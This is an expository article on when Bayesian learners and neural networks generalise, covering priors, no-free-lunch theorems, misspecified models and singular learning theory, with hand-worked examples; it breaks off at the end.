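# Generalisation guarantees for Bayesian learners and the match between priors and real tasks

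## What a Bayesian learner is and what its guarantees average over

A Bayesian learner predicts new cases from old ones. It starts with a set of hypotheses and a weight for each, and these starting weights are its *prior*. It then reweights the hypotheses by how well they predicted the data, and uses the reweighted hypotheses to make new predictions. Many theorems guarantee that such a learner will predict well on average, and researchers have used some of them to explain why neural networks generalise beyond their training sets.

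In a textbook exercise, a statistician picks the prior to suit the problem. A neural network's prior comes from its architecture and random initial weights, and nobody picked it with the next problem in mind. This matters for guarantees that hold "on average", because a learner can perform very well on average over one collection of problems but poorly over the problems people actually give it.

### A learner small enough to work by hand

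Suppose there are four inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. A *labelling* gives a label to all four, for instance 0010, so there are 2⁴ = 16 labellings, one of which is correct. The learner sees the labels of three inputs and predicts the label of the fourth. Each input has probability 1/4 of being the hidden one.

The hypotheses are the 16 labellings. The prior gives 1/4 to each constant labelling (0000 and 1111) and 1/28 to each of the other 14, so the weights add up to 1/2 + 14/28 = 1. This prior suits someone who expects a constant labelling about half the time and considers the other labellings equally likely.

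Suppose the three visible labels are 0, 0, 0. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data. Without noise in the labels, that is 1 for a labelling that fits and 0 for one that doesn't. Writing the hidden input last, only 0000 and 0001 fit. Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1 again:

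$$P(f \mid D) = \frac{P(f)\,P(D \mid f)}{\sum_g P(g)\,P(D \mid g)}$$

Here $f$ is a hypothesis, $D$ is the data, and $g$ runs over all the hypotheses. The new weights are the *posterior*. The denominator is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the prior gave to these data, which here is 1/4 + 1/28 = 8/28. So the posterior weight of 0000 is (7/28)/(8/28) = 7/8, and that of 0001 is 1/8. To predict the fourth label, the learner adds up the posterior weights of the hypotheses that give each possible label, so it assigns probability 7/8 to 0.

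If the first three labels are mixed, the learner has no basis for predicting the fourth. For example, after 0, 0, 1 the remaining labellings are 0010 and 0011. Both have prior weight 1/28, so each has posterior weight 1/2 and the learner guesses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

The hypotheses 0000 and 0001 fit the data 0, 0, 0 equally well, so the preference for 0000 comes entirely from the prior. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data just as well.

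### Priors that nobody chose

A neural network has parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, rather than a list of labellings with a weight for each. Each setting of the parameters determines a function from inputs to outputs. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, splits a network into a parameter space, a function space and a *parameter-function map*, which assigns to each setting the function it computes. The map typically sends many settings to the same function. For example, shuffling the neurons or rescaling certain weights against each other does not change the function the network computes.

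Engineers initialise a network by drawing its parameters at random. The map from parameters to functions turns this into a distribution over functions, called the network's *implicit prior*. A function that many parameter settings compute gets a large share of the probability.

The small learner could be a device with 28 settings. Seven settings compute 0000, seven compute 1111, and the other 14 each compute a different one of the remaining labellings. If a setting is picked uniformly at random, each constant labelling has probability 7/28 = 1/4, and every other labelling has probability 1/28. The device's builder need not have had any opinion about constant labellings. Rewiring the device so that seven settings compute 0110 and only one computes 0000 would change the prior, although the device could still express the same 16 functions.

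### Three things that "expected error" can mean

How often does the small learner get the hidden label wrong? The answer depends on what varies and what stays fixed.

One option is to fix the truth and average over the data sets it could produce, which we call the *fixed-truth average*. In the example, the only things left to chance are which input stays hidden and how the learner's coin lands in a tie.

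- If the truth is constant (2 labellings), the learner always sees three equal labels and predicts correctly. Its error is 0.
- If one input differs from the other three (8 labellings), then with probability 1/4 the odd input is the hidden one, and the learner sees three equal labels and gets the fourth wrong. Otherwise it sees mixed labels and guesses. Its error is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8.
- If the labels split two and two (6 labellings), the learner always sees mixed labels and guesses. Its error is 1/2.

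Most guarantees in machine learning theory are of this type, or close to it. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) gives the usual form: for any data distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random sample, the excess error is at most ε. Such a guarantee has to hold for every truth, which makes it weaker. For the small learner, the best guarantee covering all 16 truths is an error of 5/8, which is worse than tossing a coin every time. The paper illustrates the same weakness with two classification problems. In the first, the label depends on a single coordinate of the input, and in the second it depends on all of them. The first should need far less data, but the standard bounds, which depend on how flexible the class of hypotheses is, are the same for both.

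PAC-Bayes bounds soften this. They still hold for any truth, but they are looser the further the data move the learner from its prior. In the noise-free example, that distance is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is about 1.25 nats (units of natural logarithm) after three zeros and 2.64 nats after a mixed triple. The bound is therefore tighter when the data have a structure that the prior favours, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

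Another option is to let the truth vary as well, with the prior itself supplying the odds. Call this the *prior average*. It takes the errors just worked out and weights them by the prior:

2 × 1/4 × 0 + 8 × 1/28 × 5/8 + 6 × 1/28 × 1/2 = 5/28 + 3/28 = 2/7.

Jeon and Van Roy base their own theory on this kind of average. They treat every unknown quantity as random, including the process that generates the data, and ask how well an optimal Bayesian learner does in expectation.

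The odds can also come from the problems the learner actually meets. The *task distribution* is how often each possible truth occurs among those problems, and the *task average* weights the same list of errors by those frequencies. If all 16 labellings are equally common, the task average is (2 × 0 + 8 × 5/8 + 6 × 1/2)/16 = 1/2. If the learner only meets problems in which exactly one input has a different label from the other three, it is 5/8.

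The learner's average error is therefore 2/7, 1/2 or 5/8, although the learner is the same in all three cases. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes performance in general as an inner product, which is calculated by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For search algorithms, one list contains all the details of how the algorithm works and nothing about the world, and the other is the distribution of problems. He gives a counterpart for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples, as here) and concludes that how well a learner generalises is determined by how well it is "aligned" with the real distribution of targets.

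### Why the Bayesian learner is best under its own prior

The prior average has a special property: no other learner, however clever, can beat the Bayesian one on it. The proof is short. Let $A$ be any rule that turns a data set $D$ into a guess about the hidden label. If truths follow the prior $P$, the average error of $A$ is

$$\sum_D P(D)\,\bigl[\,1 - P(\text{hidden label is } A(D) \mid D)\,\bigr].$$

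The guess for one data set affects only that data set's bracket. A bracket is smallest when $A(D)$ is the label with the larger posterior probability. The Bayesian learner picks that label for every $D$, so it minimises every bracket and therefore the sum.

In the example, three equal labels have probability 2 × 8/28 = 4/7, and the smallest possible bracket is then 1/8. Mixed labels have probability 3/7, and the bracket is then 1/2 whatever the guess. The floor is therefore 4/7 × 1/8 + 3/7 × 1/2 = 2/7, which the Bayesian learner attains.

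The same argument works for a learner that issues probabilities and pays the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. Fix the data, and let $\pi$ be the Bayesian forecast and $q$ any rival. The rival's expected loss exceeds the Bayesian's by

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $y$ runs over the possible labels. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $\pi$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two forecasts agree. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, prove a general version in which the tasks may follow any distribution at all. The unique best predictor for a task distribution is the Bayesian learner that has that distribution as its prior. Anyone else's excess loss is the average divergence between the two forecasts.

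### What the proof leaves open

Put this way, the theorem also covers the task average, but for a different learner, the one whose prior equals the task distribution. That Bayesian learner is best for the tasks at hand, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the learner that somebody happens to have. The proof uses the prior both to generate the truths and to compute the posterior from which the learner guesses. If the truths come from some other distribution, the label that the learner favours may be the wrong one to favour.

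In the odd-one-out tasks, the first three labels determine the fourth. After 0, 0, 0 it must be 1, and after 0, 0, 1 it must be 0, so a Bayesian learner with equal weight on those eight labellings never gets it wrong. The learner with the 1/4 prior gets it wrong 5/8 of the time. Its average log loss is 1/4 × ln 8 + 3/4 × ln 2, about 1.04 nats, compared with 0.69 for the coin-tosser and 0 for the matched learner.

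| Learner | Truth constant (2) | One input differs (8) | Two and two (6) | Average, 1/4 prior | Average, all equal | Average, odd-one-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 1/4 prior | 0 | 5/8 | 1/2 | 2/7 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Bayesian, odd-one-out prior | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/7 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Coin-tosser | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A learner whose prior differs from the task distribution is *misspecified*. The learner with the 1/4 prior gives some weight to all 16 labellings, so on the odd-one-out tasks it has only a wrong prior. The odd-one-out learner gives 0000 no weight, so it has a wrong model when 0000 is the truth. After three zeros it predicts 1 with certainty, so the fourth zero gives it infinite log loss and rules out its last remaining hypothesis.

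The prior doesn't have to match the tasks exactly, though, and how close it has to be depends on how the predictions are scored. Suppose the two constant labellings occur with frequency 1/8 each and the other 14 with frequency 3/56 each. After three zeros, the right probability for a fourth is then (7/56)/(10/56) = 7/10. The learner's figure of 7/8 is overconfident, which raises its expected log loss, but it still guesses zero, and no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average.

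Some Bayesians would object that the prior was never meant as a claim about frequencies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, distinguish a subjective stance, on which the prior encodes what a person believes, from a pragmatic one, on which the person trusts the set of hypotheses but picks the weights for convenience or for protection against bad cases. They attribute the pragmatic stance to most practitioners. On the subjective stance, the optimality theorem implies that anyone who believes the prior must also believe that no other method will serve them better. This makes their beliefs consistent, but the error rate still depends on the tasks. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) shows that a certain regularised linear fit is optimal across many tasks when its penalty takes the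 form of the prior. The proof requires the tasks to be random draws from that prior, so believing that they are would not be enough.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The table has a column of halves because, for any hidden input and any three visible labels, exactly two labellings fit, one with 0 for the hidden input and one with 1. Any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The 16 labellings form eight such pairs, so any learner is wrong on 8 of the 16, whichever input is hidden. Guessing at random doesn't improve the average, because the probabilities of error on the two labellings in a pair add up to 1.

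This is a small example of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. The original paper, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996), shows that for any two algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets on which A has the lower expected error as targets on which B does. In the table, the learner with the 1/4 prior beats the odd-one-out learner by 1 on each of the two constant labellings and by 1/2 on each of the six even splits, for a total advantage of 5. It loses by 5/8 on each of the other eight labellings, also a total of 5.

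*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts the functions that fit the data in problems of any finite size. With $n$ inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ inputs already seen, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data, and exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them take each possible value at any unseen input. A Bayesian learner with equal weight on all functions therefore gives every label probability $1/k$ at an unseen input, however much data it has, so it memorises the data without generalising.

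Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a sharper version for prediction over time. Someone guesses on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier breakfasts turned out. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing rules. Each rule makes no errors on one history, one error on three histories, two errors on three, and three errors on one. So all the rules have the same distribution of errors, as well as the same average.

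The theorem counts errors only on unseen inputs. If the test could also include inputs from the training data, a learner that remembers their labels would err 1/8 of the time under the equal-weights average, while one that ignores the data and tosses a coin would err half the time. The theorem also requires a suitable way of scoring, such as counting mistakes. Under log loss, the learners in the table perform differently even when all 16 labellings are equally common. The coin-tosser has a loss of 0.69 nats, and the learner with the 1/4 prior has a loss of about 0.80 because it is often overconfident.

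The theorem averages over a task distribution in which every labelling is equally common. Whether anyone has grounds for weighting the possible truths that way is a separate philosophical dispute, and Wolpert presents the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions. He also warns against dismissing the theorem because the real world is not uniform. A non-uniform distribution helps a learner only if the learner's prior favours the labellings that are more common in it. The odd-one-out tasks, for example, are not uniform either, and on them the learner with the 1/4 prior does worse than chance.

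Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies when a learner tries to infer from earlier tasks which labellings to favour. Suppose three tasks arrive in a row, so that there are 16³ = 4,096 possible sequences of labellings, and the first two tasks both turn out to be 0000. Sixteen sequences remain, and each of the 16 labellings comes third in exactly one of them. To learn anything about the third task from the first two, the learner has to assume something about how tasks are related, for instance that they are independent draws from a single unknown distribution that is probably not uniform. Earlier tasks then become very informative, but the assumption is another prior, this time over task distributions, and it did not come from the earlier tasks.

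An implicit prior is harder to justify than one based on a sincere belief or a record of past tasks. It need not match anyone's beliefs, and it arose from accidents of wiring and initialisation, not from a survey of the problems the model would face. This is why Skalse calls a guarantee relative to it "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". Yet neural networks do generalise on many real problems. If they behave at all like Bayesian learners, their priors must favour the problems that people give them. The optimality theorem cannot explain this match, because it holds equally for a prior that disfavours those problems, so the explanation must lie elsewhere.

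## A simple learner with a right prior, a wrong prior and a wrong model

Under log loss, an exact formula gives the extra loss caused by a mismatch between prior and tasks. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and a learner predicts each toss in turn. The learner considers two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.9 or that it is 0.5. Its *excess log loss* on a toss is its expected log loss minus that of a predictor that knows the true probability. The sum over all tosses is the total extra loss from not knowing that probability at the start.

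### The right prior

Suppose the coin comes from a bag in which half the coins have a 0.9 chance of heads and half are fair, and the learner gives each hypothesis weight 1/2, so its prior is the task distribution. Before the first toss it gives heads a probability of 0.7. Its expected log loss is then higher than that of a learner who knows which coin it has, by 0.116 nats if the coin is biased and 0.087 if it is fair, or 0.102 on average. On the second toss the average excess falls to 0.084, because the first toss gave some evidence about the coin. The excess keeps shrinking, and its sum over all tosses never passes ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

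This limit comes from an identity. The *mutual information* between two unknown quantities is how much, on average, finding out one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. For an unknown parameter $\theta$ (here, which coin it is) and a run of data $D$, it is

$$I(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(D \mid \theta)}{P(D)}\right].$$

The numerator is the probability that someone who knows the coin's parameter would assign to the whole run, and the denominator is the marginal likelihood. Both are products with one factor per toss, so the log of their ratio is a sum with one term per toss. The expected value of each term is the learner's expected excess log loss on that toss. The total expected excess log loss over $T$ observations therefore equals the mutual information between the parameter and those observations.

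Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory and the VC Dimension*, analysed Bayesian learning in these terms. Jeon and Van Roy build their theory on the identity, written as an average: the error per observation is the mutual information divided by $T$. On each toss, the learner's excess loss equals the information, in nats, that the toss provides about the coin. Since ln 2 nats are enough to identify which of two equally likely coins is being tossed, the total excess loss can't exceed ln 2 nats.

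When the parameter can take any value in a continuous range, there is always more to learn about it, so the total error keeps growing, but slowly. For a linear regression with $d$ unknown coefficients, Jeon and Van Roy's bound on the total error after $T$ observations grows roughly as $(d/2)\ln T$, so the error per observation still goes to zero.

The identity also has a worst-case counterpart, the redundancy–capacity theorem. The smallest worst-case total excess loss that any learner can achieve equals the mutual information under the prior that makes that information largest. A worst-case guarantee under log loss is therefore also an average over that prior.

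### What a single truth costs

The bag of coins may not exist. For one fixed truth that has prior weight $w$, three lines give a bound that needs no averaging over truths. Write $Q(D)$ for the learner's marginal likelihood, $P_h(D)$ for the probability that hypothesis $h$ gives to the data, and $P_*(D)$ for the probability under the truth:

$$Q(D) = \sum_h w_h P_h(D) \;\ge\; w\,P_*(D)$$

$$-\ln Q(D) \;\le\; -\ln P_*(D) + \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

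$$\text{learner's total log loss} - \text{total log loss under the truth} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. The second follows by taking logarithms, and in the third the two sides are given names. The bound holds for every run of data, so it also holds in expectation. Solomonoff's bound for universal induction, the subject of a later section, is an instance in which $w$ depends on the length of a program.

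Bayes's rule also shows how close the learner's excess loss is to the bound. The posterior weight of the truth is $w\,P_*(D)/Q(D)$, so the excess loss so far is the logarithm of the ratio of the truth's posterior weight to its prior weight. The bound becomes tight as the posterior weight approaches 1. In the four-label example of the previous section, seeing all four labels rules out everything but the truth, so the total excess loss is exactly ln 4 = 1.39 nats if the truth is 0000, and ln 28 = 3.33 nats if it is 0010.

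For the coin, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If 0.9 is true, the log odds rise by an average of 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats per toss. This average is the divergence between the two hypotheses, so it is also the excess loss per toss of a learner that always predicts 0.5.

| Prior weight on 0.9 | Most the learner can pay in all | Tosses before 0.9 takes the lead, on average |
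|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| 1/1000 | 6.9 nats | about 19 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230 nats | about 626 |
| 0 | no limit (0.37 nats a toss) | never |

If a learner gives the biased coin a prior probability of 1/1000 and then sees 18 heads and 2 tails, its odds in favour of the biased coin rise from 1:999 to about 1.6:1. Even a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ delays the learner by only a few hours of tossing.

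This is the precise form of the claim that data wash out the prior. The extra loss is finite, but it is small only if ln(1/$w$) is small compared with the amount of data. The even prior over all labellings, which the previous section showed can't generalise, gives each labelling of $n$ inputs a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The bound is then $n$ ln 2, or 0.69 nats per label, the same as the coin-tosser's loss. So for a neural network or any other learner with an enormous number of hypotheses, the prior has to give the truth a weight that is large enough for the size of the data set, not just above zero.

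### A wrong prior over many tasks

If the truths vary and the learner's prior $Q$ differs from the task distribution $P$, its expected total is the mutual information plus a penalty. Jeon and Van Roy show that the penalty is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two priors,

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\ln\frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}.$$

It is exactly the divergence between the two distributions over data that the priors imply. This divergence can't exceed the divergence between the priors themselves, because the data depend on the prior only through the parameter.

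If the bag again holds equal numbers of biased and fair coins, but the learner gives the biased kind a prior weight of 1/1000, the divergence is ½ ln(0.5/0.001) + ½ ln(0.5/0.999) = 2.76 nats. Adding the unavoidable 0.69 nats gives a total of at most 3.45. Almost all of the penalty comes from the biased coin, which is common but which the learner thought rare. The formula penalises the opposite mistake much less. If the bag held only fair coins, a learner that put half its prior on the biased kind would incur at most 0.69 nats.

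Jeon and Van Roy's example of a wrong prior in linear regression has true coefficients drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, while the learner's prior has the same shape but a different centre, $\mu$. The extra error per observation, averaged over $T$ observations, is at most $\|\mu\|^2/2T$. (For the covariances in their theorem the constant should be $d$ times larger, which doesn't alter the rate.)

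An average that falls as 1/$T$ is what one gets from a fixed total divided by $T$, and the extra error on any particular prediction falls faster. Take the simplest case, in which the learner estimates a single number from noisy measurements, and the prior and the noise both have variance 1. After $t$ measurements, the wrong centre shifts the learner's estimate by $\mu/(t+1)$, and the extra loss on the next prediction is

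$$\frac{\mu^2}{2(t+1)(t+2)},$$

which falls as 1/$t$². These terms add up to $\mu^2/2$, exactly the divergence between the two priors. With $\mu$ = 3, the learner pays 4.5 nats in all, half of it on the first prediction. The ordinary cost of learning falls only as 1/$t$, so it soon dominates. At the tenth prediction the wrong centre costs 0.041 nats and ordinary ignorance 0.048; at the hundredth they cost 0.0004 and 0.005.

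### A wrong model

A learner whose prior gives the truth zero weight can't correct this by updating on data, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. So the learner that considers only the fair coin keeps losing 0.37 nats per toss.

If all the available hypotheses are wrong, the learner usually moves towards the one with the smallest divergence from the truth. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.9, but the learner considers only 0.7 and 0.5. The divergence from the truth is 0.116 nats for 0.7 and 0.368 for 0.5, so the log odds shift towards 0.7 by an average of 0.252 nats a toss. Once the learner has settled on 0.7, its expected log loss stays 0.116 nats a toss higher than if it knew the true chance.

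*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends this to sources whose outputs depend on their own past, and to infinitely many hypotheses that are all wrong. Its running example is a stream of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. The learner considers only rules that look back a fixed number of steps, which is not enough to determine whether a long block has so far had an odd or an even length. Rules with longer memories can approximate the source arbitrarily well, but none matches it exactly. Under the paper's conditions, the posterior density of a hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between its divergence from the source and the smallest divergence available.

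The conditions concern the prior and the data source jointly. Shalizi writes that, at least with his techniques, conditions on the prior alone don't seem able to guarantee convergence when the model is wrong. He finds a related gap in the classical theorem for right models. Doob proved in 1949 that the data streams on which a Bayesian learner fails to converge to the truth have prior probability zero, which is another guarantee averaged over the prior. But with a continuum of hypotheses, the true source generally has prior probability zero too, so the learner could still fail to converge on data from it.

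Shalizi also bounds how badly the posterior's forecasts can generalise. For a countable list of hypotheses, an elementary version follows from the three lines above if we replace the truth with the best available hypothesis. The learner's total log loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most ln(1/$w$), where $w$ is now that hypothesis's weight. Any excess loss per observation therefore shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

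The error of the best hypothesis depends on the problem. In another of Jeon and Van Roy's regressions, the learner leaves out one of the $d$ features. Its error then has a part that vanishes with more data and a permanent part of $1/(2d\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With ten features and a noise variance of 0.01, the permanent part is 5 nats per prediction. It is this large because the learner treats the effect of the missing feature as noise, but its model assumes very little noise, so its predictions are badly overconfident. If the model instead assumes a noise variance large enough to include the missing feature's effect, the predictions are no longer overconfident and the permanent part drops to ½ ln(1 + 1/($d\sigma^2$)), or 1.2 nats, even though the model is still wrong.

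The same split between permanent and vanishing error applies when the model is deliberately too small. Jeon and Van Roy analyse a learner whose prior covers only networks with $n$ hidden units, when the labels come from a network with infinitely many. The permanent error is at most a constant divided by $n$, but a larger network needs more data. If a fixed computing budget limits the product of parameters and examples, their bound is smallest when both grow roughly as the square root of the budget. They note that this agrees, up to logarithmic factors, with what Hoffmann and colleagues measured in 2022.

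### A posterior that never settles

A learner with a wrong model may not find even its best hypothesis, although the results above suggest that it should. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) constructs a problem in which the best classifier has substantial prior weight and the data are unlimited, yet the posterior keeps giving more weight to worse classifiers.

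Each example has a label of 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin, and is either easy or hard. There is an infinite list of classifiers. The one good classifier is wrong 20% of the time. All the others are right on every easy example and guess independently and at random on the hard ones. If 60% of examples are hard, these bad classifiers are wrong 30% of the time.

Bayes's rule needs hypotheses that give probabilities, but a classifier outputs only labels. The standard conversion pairs each classifier with an error rate and assumes that this rate is the same for every input. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the data has almost no log loss when paired with an error rate near zero. One that makes mistakes on a fifth of the data has its lowest log loss, 0.50 nats per example, when paired with an error rate of 0.2.

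After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, the good classifier has lost about 500 nats. Any given bad classifier has a 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ chance of having guessed all the hard examples correctly, but the list is infinite, and one that has done so appears somewhere around position 2⁶⁰⁰. Grünwald and Langford require a prior that falls off slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the position on the list, so this lucky classifier has a prior weight of about 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. That weight adds a penalty of 600 × ln 2 = 416 nats, so the lucky classifier wins by about 84 nats, apart from corrections that grow only logarithmically. It will still be wrong on 30% of new examples, because it guessed the hard ones correctly by chance.

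More data won't eliminate the bad classifiers' lead. Over the next 1,000 examples, this particular one fails on about half of the hard cases and loses its lead, but another near position 2¹²⁰⁰ has been right all along. Its margin over the good classifier is 168 nats, double the earlier margin. Giving the good classifier a prior weight of 0.99 would make no difference, since that adds a fixed advantage while the margin against it keeps growing.

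The data don't wash out the prior in Grünwald and Langford's problem because the truth isn't among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis claims a single error rate for all inputs, while the real examples are easy or hard. When the truth is among the hypotheses, there is a limit on how much better its rivals can be expected to fit the data by luck. If the data come from the truth, the probability a rival gives to them, divided by the probability the truth gives to them, has an expected value of at most 1, however many examples there are. The same holds for the prior-weighted sum of these ratios over all the rivals, even if there are infinitely many. In Grünwald and Langford's problem, the rivals have to be compared with the good classifier at its error rate of 0.2 instead. For a bad classifier with a claimed error rate near zero, the expected ratio per example is about 0.7 × (0.8/0.8 + 0.2/0.2)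 = 1.4. Over n examples the expected ratio grows roughly as 1.4ⁿ, so the limit of 1 no longer holds.

Although the posterior puts its weight on worse classifiers, the learner makes better forecasts than the good classifier, as measured by log loss. The argument from the three lines, applied to the lucky classifier, shows that the learner loses at most about 0.42 nats per example, compared with 0.50 for the good classifier. The lucky classifiers agree on easy examples and disagree on hard ones, so their average is more confident on the easy ones, whereas the good classifier has to assign the same 20% chance of error to every example.

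The increase in error is clearest for learners that pick a single classifier, either the one with the most posterior weight or the one that gives the shortest description of the data (minimum description length, or MDL). When the best error rate is 0.2, the construction can raise theirs to almost 0.36. For the full Bayesian learner, which averages over classifiers, Grünwald and Langford alter the construction slightly and prove that the error can come close to 0.259. They suspect that the larger gap holds there too. Their earlier conference paper of the same title sketched a proof of that larger gap, but the journal version claims only the smaller one.

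The learner's error rate also has a ceiling. Each time the learner gets a label wrong, it has given the right label a probability of at most 1/2 and so loses at least ln 2 nats. Its total loss can't much exceed the good classifier's, which limits the number of mistakes. If the best classifier errs 1% of the time, the learner errs at most about 8% of the time in the long run. Once the best error rate passes 11%, the ceiling is above 1/2 and is no longer useful.

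In one variation, Grünwald and Langford draw a classifier from the prior and build the data so that this classifier is the best one. The prior over classifiers is then exactly the task distribution, but the learner still fails with probability 1 because its model misdescribes the noise in the data.

Grünwald and Langford argue that people use Bayesian inference with wrong models all the time, because they seldom know how the noise depends on the input. This is their answer to the objection that the method was not designed for wrong models. To check that they had converted the classifiers fairly, they described the problem to three professed Bayesians, who all said they would do the conversion in the same way. They agree that nobody is likely to meet their example in practice, and argue only that related trouble could occur in realistic problems.

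Other theorems show that Bayesian learners converge to the best hypothesis of a wrong model. They typically assume either that the set of hypotheses is simple, such as a finite set, or that it contains every mixture of its hypotheses. The construction violates both assumptions. With a finite list of $n$ classifiers, the failure to converge is temporary, and the analysis covers only samples smaller than the base-2 logarithm of $n$. That limit is about 30 examples for a billion classifiers, and could be up to a million examples for a model with a million on-off switches, if its settings behaved like the bad classifiers.

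### Repairs and their limits

The same prior works well in a different procedure. Grünwald and Langford consider a learner that picks the classifier $c$ with the smallest value of

$$\text{error rate on the data} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(c)) + \ln m}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of examples. They prove that its error rate approaches the best available for every source of independent examples and every prior that gives each classifier some weight. In the example, the good classifier's score tends to 0.2. The lucky classifier has no errors on the data, but its prior weight gives it a penalty of √(0.416/2), about 0.46, and it loses. This procedure isn't Bayesian, and it produces a classifier, not a probability forecast.

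The obvious Bayesian repair is to enlarge the model. If the hypotheses include every way in which noise could depend on the input, they include the truth and the usual theorems apply, but Grünwald and Langford warn that the learner may then need far more data. Adding only mixtures of the existing hypotheses takes less data, but it can make classification worse. They give an example with three classifiers that are each wrong a third of the time. In each case, one classifier is right and the other two both follow the same coin toss. An equal mixture has a lower log loss than any of the three (0.55 nats against 0.64), so a learner that includes mixtures should converge to it. But the mixture predicts what the majority predicts, so the coin toss decides its answer and it is wrong half the time.

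A third repair keeps the model and slows down the learning. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, propose a posterior of the form

$$\text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}^{\eta},$$

with a *learning rate* $\eta$, between 0 and 1, that the learner chooses from the data. Ordinary Bayes has $\eta$ = 1. A smaller value makes each observation count for less while the prior keeps its full force.

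In the problem with the infinite list, $\eta$ = 1/2 is enough. After 1,000 examples, the good classifier's loss counts as 250 nats instead of 500, while the lucky classifier's handicap is still 416. The good classifier's closest rivals are now the bad classifiers that guessed about two-thirds of the hard examples correctly. They are much more common than the perfect ones, but their handicap and halved loss add up to 284 nats, so the good classifier wins with 250.

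However, the right value of $\eta$ depends on the problem. If the bad classifiers err 21% of the time instead of 30%, the same calculation requires $\eta$ to fall to about 0.13. (Picking a bad classifier matters less in that case, since it makes only one extra mistake per hundred.) Lowering $\eta$ also wastes data when the model is right. At $\eta$ = 1/2, the coin learner with a weight of 1/1000 on the truth needs about 38 tosses to overcome its prior instead of 19. Some Bayesian neural networks even predict better with a posterior sharper than the ordinary one. The section after next discusses this "cold posterior" effect.

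A lower learning rate also can't supply a hypothesis that the model lacks. Zero prior weight stays zero at every value of $\eta$, so the learner that considers only a fair coin still loses 0.37 nats per toss. The regression with a missing feature also has the same permanent error of 5 nats, because $\eta$ changes how fast the learner reweights its hypotheses but leaves each hypothesis's predictions as overconfident as before.

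## Singular learning theory and the charge of circularity

A Bayesian learner with $d$ unknown regression coefficients loses about $(d/2)\ln T$ nats in total over $T$ observations, or roughly $d/2n$ on the prediction after the $n$th. This formula can greatly overestimate the loss of neural networks. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives the example of a network with 500,000 parameters that learns from 50,000 images of handwritten digits. The formula would put its excess loss at 5 nats per image, more than the 2.3 nats lost by guessing evenly among the ten digits, but such networks generalise well in practice. *Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe and others have developed since the late 1990s, replaces $d/2$ with a number that is often much smaller.

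### Watanabe's theorem

After $n$ observations, the learner's expected excess log loss on the next one is

$$\frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where $o(1/n)$ stands for terms that shrink faster than $1/n$. The number $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*, which also goes by the name of real log canonical threshold (RLCT). Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, apply the theorem to neural networks. The expectation is a fixed-truth average in the sense of the first section.

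The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one source and that some setting of the parameters gives the true distribution exactly, in which case the truth is *realisable*. The parameters must lie in a bounded region, and the divergence between truth and model must be an analytic function of them, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The learner must also predict with its whole posterior. If it uses only its best-fitting setting, a different and generally larger constant replaces λ.

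In a *regular* model, every setting gives a different distribution, and every small change of setting changes the forecasts to first order. Then λ = $d/2$ for every truth. Neural networks are *singular*, because curves or surfaces of settings can compute the same function. Their λ can be far below $d/2$ and can vary with the truth.

### Counting the nearly true settings

Let $K(w)$ be the divergence between the truth and the model at setting $w$, and let $V(t)$ be the prior probability of all settings with $K(w) < t$. These are the nearly true settings. As the tolerance $t$ shrinks,

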